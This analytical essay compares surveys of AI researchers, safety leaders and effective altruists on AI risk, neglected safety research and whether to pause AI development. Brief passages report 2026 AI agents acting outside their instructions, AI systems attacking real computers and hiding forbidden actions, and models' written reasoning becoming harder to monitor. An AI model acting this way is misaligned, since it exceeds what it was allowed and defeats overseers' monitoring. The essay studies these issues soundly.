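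They also disagreed about method. The concerned group was more willing to rely on arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. Field connects the split among AI experts with a similar distinction drawn by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an *engineering* approach start with the faults of existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take a *philosophy* approach start with very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that would be unrealistic today. Engineers can reasonably question reasoning that nobody can test, and philosophers can reply just as reasonably that it may be too late to act on the result by the time a test is possible.

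It is unclear how many mainstream researchers hold the "normal technology" view. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to hold it, and one respondent feared people deploying fairly "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not a rogue superintelligence. But a researcher can worry more about AI's users than about AI itself and still expect it to become an agent one day.

ESPAI asked more directly what AI will be like. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, most of which bear on whether people can trust or control them. For ten of the traits, the median answer was at least an even chance. The exception was "take actions to attain power", which matters most to the agent picture. When asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, 61% said this was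 unlikely or very unlikely. The typical respondent therefore seems to have expected capable systems that are hard to understand, but was less inclined to expect them to seek power, a combination that doesn't fully match either picture.

The simplest form of the tool picture became harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, acted outside their instructions in several cases. Someone who holds the agent picture will see this as an early form of instrumental convergence, in which a system takes steps nobody asked for because they help with its task. A defender of the tool picture can answer that breaking rules to finish an assigned job is a sign of bad product design, not of an agent having lasting aims of its own. If companies and regulators learn from such cases in time, the cases are easier to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's position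 than with the claim that people can always turn AI off.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said that this kind of real-world evidence could change their minds, but their crux required more than misbehaviour: an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The ESPAI, UCL and Field surveys all predate these incidents.

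## Which safety work does each group think is neglected?

The alignment researchers in the 2024 surveys were most enthusiastic about testing AI systems and working out what happens inside them, but they thought the field was missing plausible approaches. Safety leaders at the 2026 Summit mainly wanted extra resources for stopping people from using AI to seize power, and few picked technical research. Most mainstream ML researchers want society to give safety research more priority, but they don't consider the alignment problem more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. No survey seems to have asked effective altruists in general which kinds of safety research deserve more effort.

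A line of research is neglected if it gets less effort than its promise deserves. Most surveys collected views on how promising the research is, but not on how much effort it already gets.

### How alignment researchers rank research directions

AE Studio took a list of research directions from an existing overview of the field and asked alignment researchers how promising each one was. From most to least popular, they fell into four groups:

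1. *Evaluations and interpretability.* Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, while interpretability researchers study its internal workings to find out why.
2. *Controlling or correcting models.* This includes removing deception, editing a model's behaviour after training, and making sure its goals hold up in new situations.
3. *Having AI solve alignment.* Researchers would build AI systems to do much of the alignment research for them, as OpenAI planned to do in its "superalignment" project.
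4. *Theory.* Theorists look for foundations, such as designs that are provably safe, or ways to build an AI that reliably lets people correct it.

The training programme MATS told AE Studio that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 had much the same preferences, ranking understanding existing models first and theory last. The ranking is therefore probably not specific to one sample.

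It is poor evidence of neglect, though. Most researchers presumably think their own specialty is promising, so a specialty that employs many people gets many votes. Men also outnumbered women almost 9 to 1 in the sample. Among 719 later MATS applicants, mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, was the research interest that leaned most towards men, and AI governance was the one that leaned most towards women. A more balanced sample might have been slightly less keen on interpretability.

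AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because this work offers quick, measurable and prestigious results. It calls these approaches a "local optimum", meaning that they seem better than similar approaches but may be worse than very different ones. That may be so, but measurable progress is also a good reason to favour a method, because researchers can find out when they are wrong. In their written answers, some respondents complained that the field had no objective way to measure the impact of research.

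### If the field is not on track, what should it do?

Alignment researchers generally did not think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. They were still fairly hopeful about making significant progress by then.

AE Studio, which specialises in neglected approaches, concludes that more of them deserve support. The "not on track" answers don't establish this, because they are equally consistent with a need for more effort on existing methods. The answers about coverage are better evidence because they concern missing approaches, but they don't show which of those are any good. AE Studio also acknowledges that the approaches it has in mind would probably all count as theory, which its respondents rated lowest.

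There is a better argument for its conclusion than the one it gives. Suppose four approaches each have an independent 10% chance of solving alignment. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Now suppose a funder can either double the effort on one of the four, which raises its chance from 10% to 12%, or start a fifth approach with a 5% chance. The overall chance becomes

1 − 0.88 × 0.9³ ≈ 36%

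in the first case and

1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 38%

in the second. The new approach is the better investment even though it is only half as promising as the others. If its chance were 1%, however, the total would be about 35%, and the funder should choose the established approach. The argument therefore depends on how promising the particular new idea is, which nobody can learn from a survey about the field as a whole.

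MATS remarked that AI safety funders seem to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. If so, some ideas may never get the small amount of money needed to find out whether their chance of success is closer to 5% or 1%. This is a reasonable argument for small exploratory grants, but a weaker one for large programmes.

More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. The fields they named included cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and philosophy. One respondent complained that the computer scientists who dominate alignment know little about human nature. But AE Studio received few practical proposals for bringing other disciplines in. Another suggested source of new ideas was research on AGI that works like a human brain, which AE Studio considered a good option for newcomers.

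### Where would another $10 million help?

A later survey came closer to measuring neglect by asking what extra money would achieve. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of key papers on AI safety and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the subjects they knew from a list of 105 research areas, and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5:

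- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million of additional funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows a selection.

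| Rank | Research area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that tests have missed or models hide | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
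| 44 | Controlling access to AI systems | 4 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 10 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 |
| 59 | Embedded agency (theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 11 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 76 | How training finds good solutions (optimization theory) | 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

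Some of these rankings depend on very few people. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have ranked sixth.

The broad pattern is more reliable. Evaluations and monitoring rank near the top and theory well below, much as they did among alignment researchers a year earlier. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that evaluations of dangerous abilities are underfunded relative to their importance. The high tractability scores support this, but the written comments add little, since only five of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle.

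The two-year limit hardly explains theory's low ranking, though two years may well be too short for theory to produce anything measurable. On importance alone, with no time limit or budget, decision theory would rise only from 53rd to 51st and embedded agency from 59th to 58th. These low marks also came from people who had picked the subject as one they knew about. The definition of importance may have counted against these topics, though, because many dangers that could kill 100 people involve present-day systems, while this kind of theory is mostly about far more capable ones.

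"Theory" also covers very different topics. General questions about how machine learning works, which few people would call alignment research, ranked lowest. The theory of how to evaluate AI systems ranked 24th.

The survey shows another kind of neglect in computer security. Experts gave access control one of the highest scores for importance, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Their scores showed a similar gap between importance and what the money would achieve for protecting the supply chain and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer programmes for such work, which would rank lower if judged by promise alone.

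Consensus documents are less useful for finding neglected work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, went through several rounds of comments from researchers, AI developers and officials. Its organisers designed it to bring together points of broad agreement, so it is unlikely to contain ideas that most of the field has overlooked.

### Interpretability changes direction

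AE Studio reported interpretability and evaluations together at the top of its ranking, but O'Brien and colleagues split interpretability into several areas, which ranked very differently. Applying interpretability methods came 13th. Feature and circuit analysis, which aims to identify the concepts inside a network and trace how they combine, came 60th.

The experts disagreed strongly about circuit analysis. The variance of its importance ratings was 2.95, against 0.55 for applied interpretability, so some people must have scored it very high and others very low. The gap between the two averages is 0.95, and its standard error is roughly

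√(2.95/7 + 0.55/8) ≈ 0.70

A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The ratings are better evidence that people disagree about this research than that they generally think it isn't worth doing.

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since moved towards applications. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. It had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates more on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

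Part of the reason is that many developers look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, and this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of their reasoning, inspecting their internal activity directly becomes more useful. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

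These reasons explain why applied work has become more urgent, but they don't show that full understanding was a bad goal. Companies with models to monitor have an obvious use for tools that work soon. If they put less effort into reverse-engineering, people who still find it promising will have a stronger case for calling it neglected. That claim would have sounded odd in early 2024, when interpretability was one of the most popular subjects in the field.

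### What safety leaders want more of

The organisers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked attendees whether the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", meaning with the next bit of money or time. They scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

AI-enabled human takeover, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, had the highest average score, +0.78. Of the 59 published respondents, 43 wanted more resources for it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-run future good rather than just avoid disaster, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most people associate with the field, scored −0.14.

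The answers behind that average varied with when attendees expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. In memos written for the event, attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought the problem could be solvable and that developers had already dealt with many of the worrying signs. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be extremely dangerous in more capable systems.

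The question came closer to measuring neglect than AE Studio's did, and some attendees answered it as a question about neglect. One thought all the listed problems were badly underfunded, so they chose the ones that seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spending on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies would probably deal with it.

But a reader of the results on the EA Forum pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget and had to mark something down to pay for the rest. For the second group, "less" for misaligned AI could mean only that it already gets the most and can best afford a cut. The order of the three scores makes sense on either reading, but the negative score is hard to interpret without knowing how many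 people had a fixed budget in mind. Memos that some attendees had read beforehand may also have contributed to the high score for human takeover.

In another question, attendees could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the US and China were the most popular. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15%, or about nine of the 58 people who answered. If everyone had picked three fields at random, each would have got

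3 / 14 ≈ 21%

so technical research did worse than chance would predict, unless many people chose fewer than three.

Safety leaders may still think technical research is essential but believe that the next dollar does more good elsewhere, especially as AI companies already fund much of it. The memos generally described the field as shorter of talent than of money, and extra funding helps less when there is nobody to hire. The leaders' answers don't contradict the 2024 ranking, because AE Studio asked which kinds of technical work were promising without comparing them with policy. It also surveyed working researchers rather than leaders from across the field.

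In the memos, some attendees considered having AI do the alignment research a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differed much from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. The 2024 respondents had been fairly unenthusiastic about this approach, but AI systems could do far less research then.

The two specialist surveys are hard to compare on the Summit's top priority. O'Brien and colleagues listed technical methods for preventing AI from concentrating power as a research area, but they got too few ratings to rank it. They invited similar numbers of experts for each category, so the shortage of ratings may be a sign that few people know this subject well. It may equally be an accident of who replied, since all the areas on privacy and fairness also got too few ratings to rank.

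### How much priority do ML researchers give safety?

In ESPAI 2023, 70% of 1,329 respondents thought that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Support for safety research may have grown more than this since 2016, because Grace and colleagues asked about priority relative to the current level. Safety research grew a great deal over those years, so a researcher who wanted a fixed amount of it would have become less likely to ask for more.

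However, the 70% doesn't show that ML researchers share the safety field's priorities. Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as any AI-related research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than improve their abilities. Their examples included research on long-term existential risks, but also making algorithms easier to understand, mathematical verification of AI systems, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. Half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. Somebody who cares only about discrimination in hiring could want more safety research under this definition. The question also didn't mention what society would have to give up to fund more safety research.

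The survey's questions about Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem are a better test of support for alignment research. Grace and colleagues found that just over half of respondents rated the problem at least very important, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

This combination is possible because, in the terms that O'Brien and colleagues use, a problem can score high on importance but low on tractability, and so get only a middling score for promise. Access control is an example from their list. Some ML researchers may also have thought it too early to work on the faults of systems that didn't exist yet. The ML researchers all answered in October 2023, and the kind of misbehaviour that Lindsey describes could have changed their minds since. They had already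 rated Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents did in 2016.

Neither ML researchers in 2023 nor safety leaders in 2026 chose misaligned AI as the top priority for more work, probably for different reasons. The leaders were deciding where to add resources in a community that already devotes a lot of them to the problem, while the ML researchers were comparing it with everything else in AI, a field where only a small fraction of people work on it.

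## Do the groups want AI development to slow down?

In early 2024, over 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Mainstream ML researchers were split. In ESPAI 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of effective altruists. The closest evidence is an online poll with 39 votes, which leaned towards strong regulation or a pause under certain conditions.

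### Wanting a pause while doing research that may speed AI up

The statement on AE Studio's form was "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." It combines two policies, so the answers don't show how many people wanted development to stop altogether. It also leaves out who would enforce a pause and whether every country would take part.

Yet most of the same researchers disagreed that safety and capabilities work are mutually exclusive, and rejected a ban on alignment research that might advance capabilities. This seems inconsistent, since one might expect people who think AI is moving too fast to avoid speeding it up.

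But the pause statement is about the whole industry, while the statements on capabilities are about what alignment researchers can do in their own work. A researcher who wants the industry to stop for years could still run a project that would bring dangerous AI forward by a day but save the safety field a month of work. Safety and capabilities work can also overlap, since a model that reliably does what people ask is both safer and more useful.

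AE Studio's interpretation is similar, that capabilities research is moving too fast for alignment work to speed it up much. If so, alarm at the industry's pace would explain both answers, though AE Studio calls for a more precise follow-up.

Two respondents found the capabilities questions unclear. Random confusion would tend to push a group's answers towards an even split, so it is unlikely to have produced a clear lean towards "no".

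The two majorities may also consist partly of different people. If 60% supported a pause and 60% saw no conflict between safety and capabilities work, as few as 20% might have held both views (60 + 60 − 100). Anyone could check the real overlap in the anonymised answers that AE Studio released.

AE Studio connects support for a pause with the finding that researchers didn't think alignment was on track. *Our current big stupid*, an essay by a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI, appears to discuss the same results and says more definitely that researchers want a pause so that alignment can catch up. That is probably true of many of them, but others may have wanted to give governments time to write rules or been more worried about misuse.

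### What pace do ML researchers prefer?

Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents in October 2023 which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". The median respondent chose the current speed.

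Comparing AE Studio's 60% with ESPAI's 5% exaggerates the difference, even though "much slower" sounds closest to "dramatically slowing". ESPAI respondents could express a mild preference for slower progress, but an alignment researcher who wanted a modest slowdown had to either reject AE Studio's statement or agree with a stronger policy than they wanted. Equating "dramatically slowing" with "somewhat slower" would be just as wrong, because someone who wants progress to be 20% slower may strongly oppose a pause.

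The fairest comparison is between the shares who wanted any slowdown. Almost everyone who supports a pause presumably wants slower progress, so at least about 60% of AE Studio's respondents wanted a slowdown, compared with 35% in ESPAI. The gap is therefore at least about 25 points, rather than 55. The surveys were only about four months apart, so their dates probably explain little of it.

Two other differences between the surveys affect the comparison in opposite ways. One is that ESPAI's question ruled out the possibility that a rival company or country would race ahead, while AE Studio's did not. Some AE Studio respondents who would have welcomed a worldwide slowdown may have disagreed because they worried about rivals, which suggests that the true gap is larger.

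On the other hand, every ESPAI respondent had published at a leading venue, while AE Studio's sample included people who had never published a paper. One respondent's analysis with AE Studio's online tool suggested that the published researchers were less supportive of a pause. As an illustration, if half the sample had published, overall support was 62%, and support was 20 points lower among the published researchers, then 52% of them and 72% of the rest would have supported a pause. The gap between published alignment researchers and ML researchers would then be 17 points, which is substantial but much smaller than the gap between 60% and 5%.

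### Should AI develop as quickly as possible?

In summer 2024, the UCL team asked about the opposite position, that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Those who disagreed did not necessarily want a slowdown, since someone who likes the current pace would also disagree. The 29% falls between the 16% of ESPAI respondents who wanted much faster progress and the 39% who wanted at least somewhat faster progress, so the two surveys give a similar picture of a divided field.

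Few researchers seem preoccupied with the pace of AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them for their greatest worry, 1.6% of the answers mentioned the speed of development, and 1.0% mentioned that progress might stall.

Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were significantly more likely to want AI to develop as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to worry most about existential risk, but few of them did, and as a group they tended to see more benefits than risks.

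Field asked directly when "we should build AGI".

| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| All respondents | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |

Among the safety researchers, 75% seem to have chosen "eventually, but not soon", and the other 25% one of the faster options. Those percentages require the number of people answering to be a multiple of four, and the group had only ten members, so the result probably describes six people against two. About 49% of academics chose "eventually" or "never", which is 26 points below the safety researchers' 75%. With eight people in one group and about 55 in the other, the standard error of that difference is roughly

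0.5 × √(1/8 + 1/55) ≈ 0.19

or 19 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The result for industry is nearly as fragile, since 36% appears to mean five people out of 14.

Field's larger combined sample suggests that a preference for waiting may reflect doubts about control more than a belief that AGI is close. People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, with an average of 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Preferred timing had almost no relationship with whether people thought AGI was too far away to worry about (r = 0.09).

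Researchers can be cautious about AGI without supporting a halt. In the AAAI survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which may cover the same survey, reports that a smaller but notable group wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems. Most respondents either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, though some of those who doubted enforcement might welcome a halt if it could work.

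### Effective altruists and the case for delay

Effective altruists were debating a pause long before anyone tried to survey opinions on it. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collected essays on the costs and benefits of pausing or slowing some kinds of AI progress. AE Studio reported a figure on pausing for alignment researchers only.

Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked EA Forum readers to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from accelerating superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. The 39 votes were distributed as follows:

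| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US laboratory | 5% |

About 38% (15 of the 39) wanted a pause now or no AGI at all. That isn't directly comparable with AE Studio's 60%, partly because the scale had a separate position for regulation heavy enough to make progress very slow, which AE Studio's respondents could have counted as "dramatically slowing". Even a random sample of 39 would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and these voters were self-selected. Some also had views that didn't fit a single position on the scale. One chose moderate regulation, then noticed that they would also support several conditional pauses further along.

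*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* used Max Tegmark's division of the safety community into opposing camps and concluded that most of effective altruism wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". The post gave no figures, and Denkenberger's poll provides some evidence against its conclusion, since only two of the 39 voters favoured acceleration. But the author was especially concerned about where the movement's money and influence lay, which a poll of forum readers can't measure.

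Denkenberger also asked which personal actions were acceptable. Of the 27 people who voted, between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted capabilities work. As with AE Studio's alignment researchers, some people who wanted the industry to slow down didn't want individuals to stay out of it. Denkenberger suggests the wording could explain this, because the personal question was about what is permissible and the other was about what would be best.

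In the discussion below the poll, Denkenberger gave a calculation for deciding whether to delay. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war, pose an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and advanced AI would largely remove them if it went well. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk. If building AI now carries a 10% risk, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk to below 9%.

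This helps explain why people with different estimates of AI risk might disagree about a pause even if they agreed about everything else. For someone who starts at 25%, the Summit's median, a decade's pause needs to remove only a twenty-fifth of the AI risk to be worthwhile. It needs to remove a fifth for someone who starts at ESPAI's 5%. If the other dangers were ten times as large, waiting a decade would add nearly ten percentage points of risk, and no amount of progress on safety could justify the wait for the second person.

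The calculation leaves out a lot, including the benefits people would miss in the meantime. Denkenberger also worried that a pause might become permanent, that risk might rise when it ended, or that the world would get only one chance to pause. A commenter questioned the assumption that AI would reduce the other dangers, because AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a companion poll on LessWrong with about 30 voters, let people vote on each proposal separately. An immediate, worldwide pause got the most support. Support for a pause by one country acting alone was close to zero, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI. The sample is tiny, and many of the voters may have been neither alignment researchers nor effective altruists. Still, the results show that support for a pause can depend heavily on whether it applies worldwide, which AE Studio's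 statement didn't specify.

### Has opinion changed since 2024?

None of these surveys can show a trend. Grace and colleagues first asked about the pace of progress in 2023 and have not published a later result, and AE Studio and UCL each surveyed researchers only once. Tech Brew notes that the UCL answers predate reasoning models. The published results of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security include no question about whether AI should slow down. One attendee wanted to add a slowdown or pause to the list of priorities and give it "much more". The attendee accepted that it would be hard to achieve but saw the alternatives as fragile.

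Open letters and signed statements appear more often than surveys, but they don't measure how opinion divides within a group. If 1,000 of the 165,226 authors on UCL's list signed a call for a pause, that would be 0.6% of them. The other 99.4% could include opponents, supporters who disliked the wording, people who feared their employer's reaction and people who never saw the letter. Organisers also choose whom to approach, so a long list of signatures may reflect a good campaign as much as a widespread view.

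A statement about AI risk may not address the speed of development. The best-known example, from May 2023, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A researcher who signed it could want either a pause or faster progress with more money for safety research.
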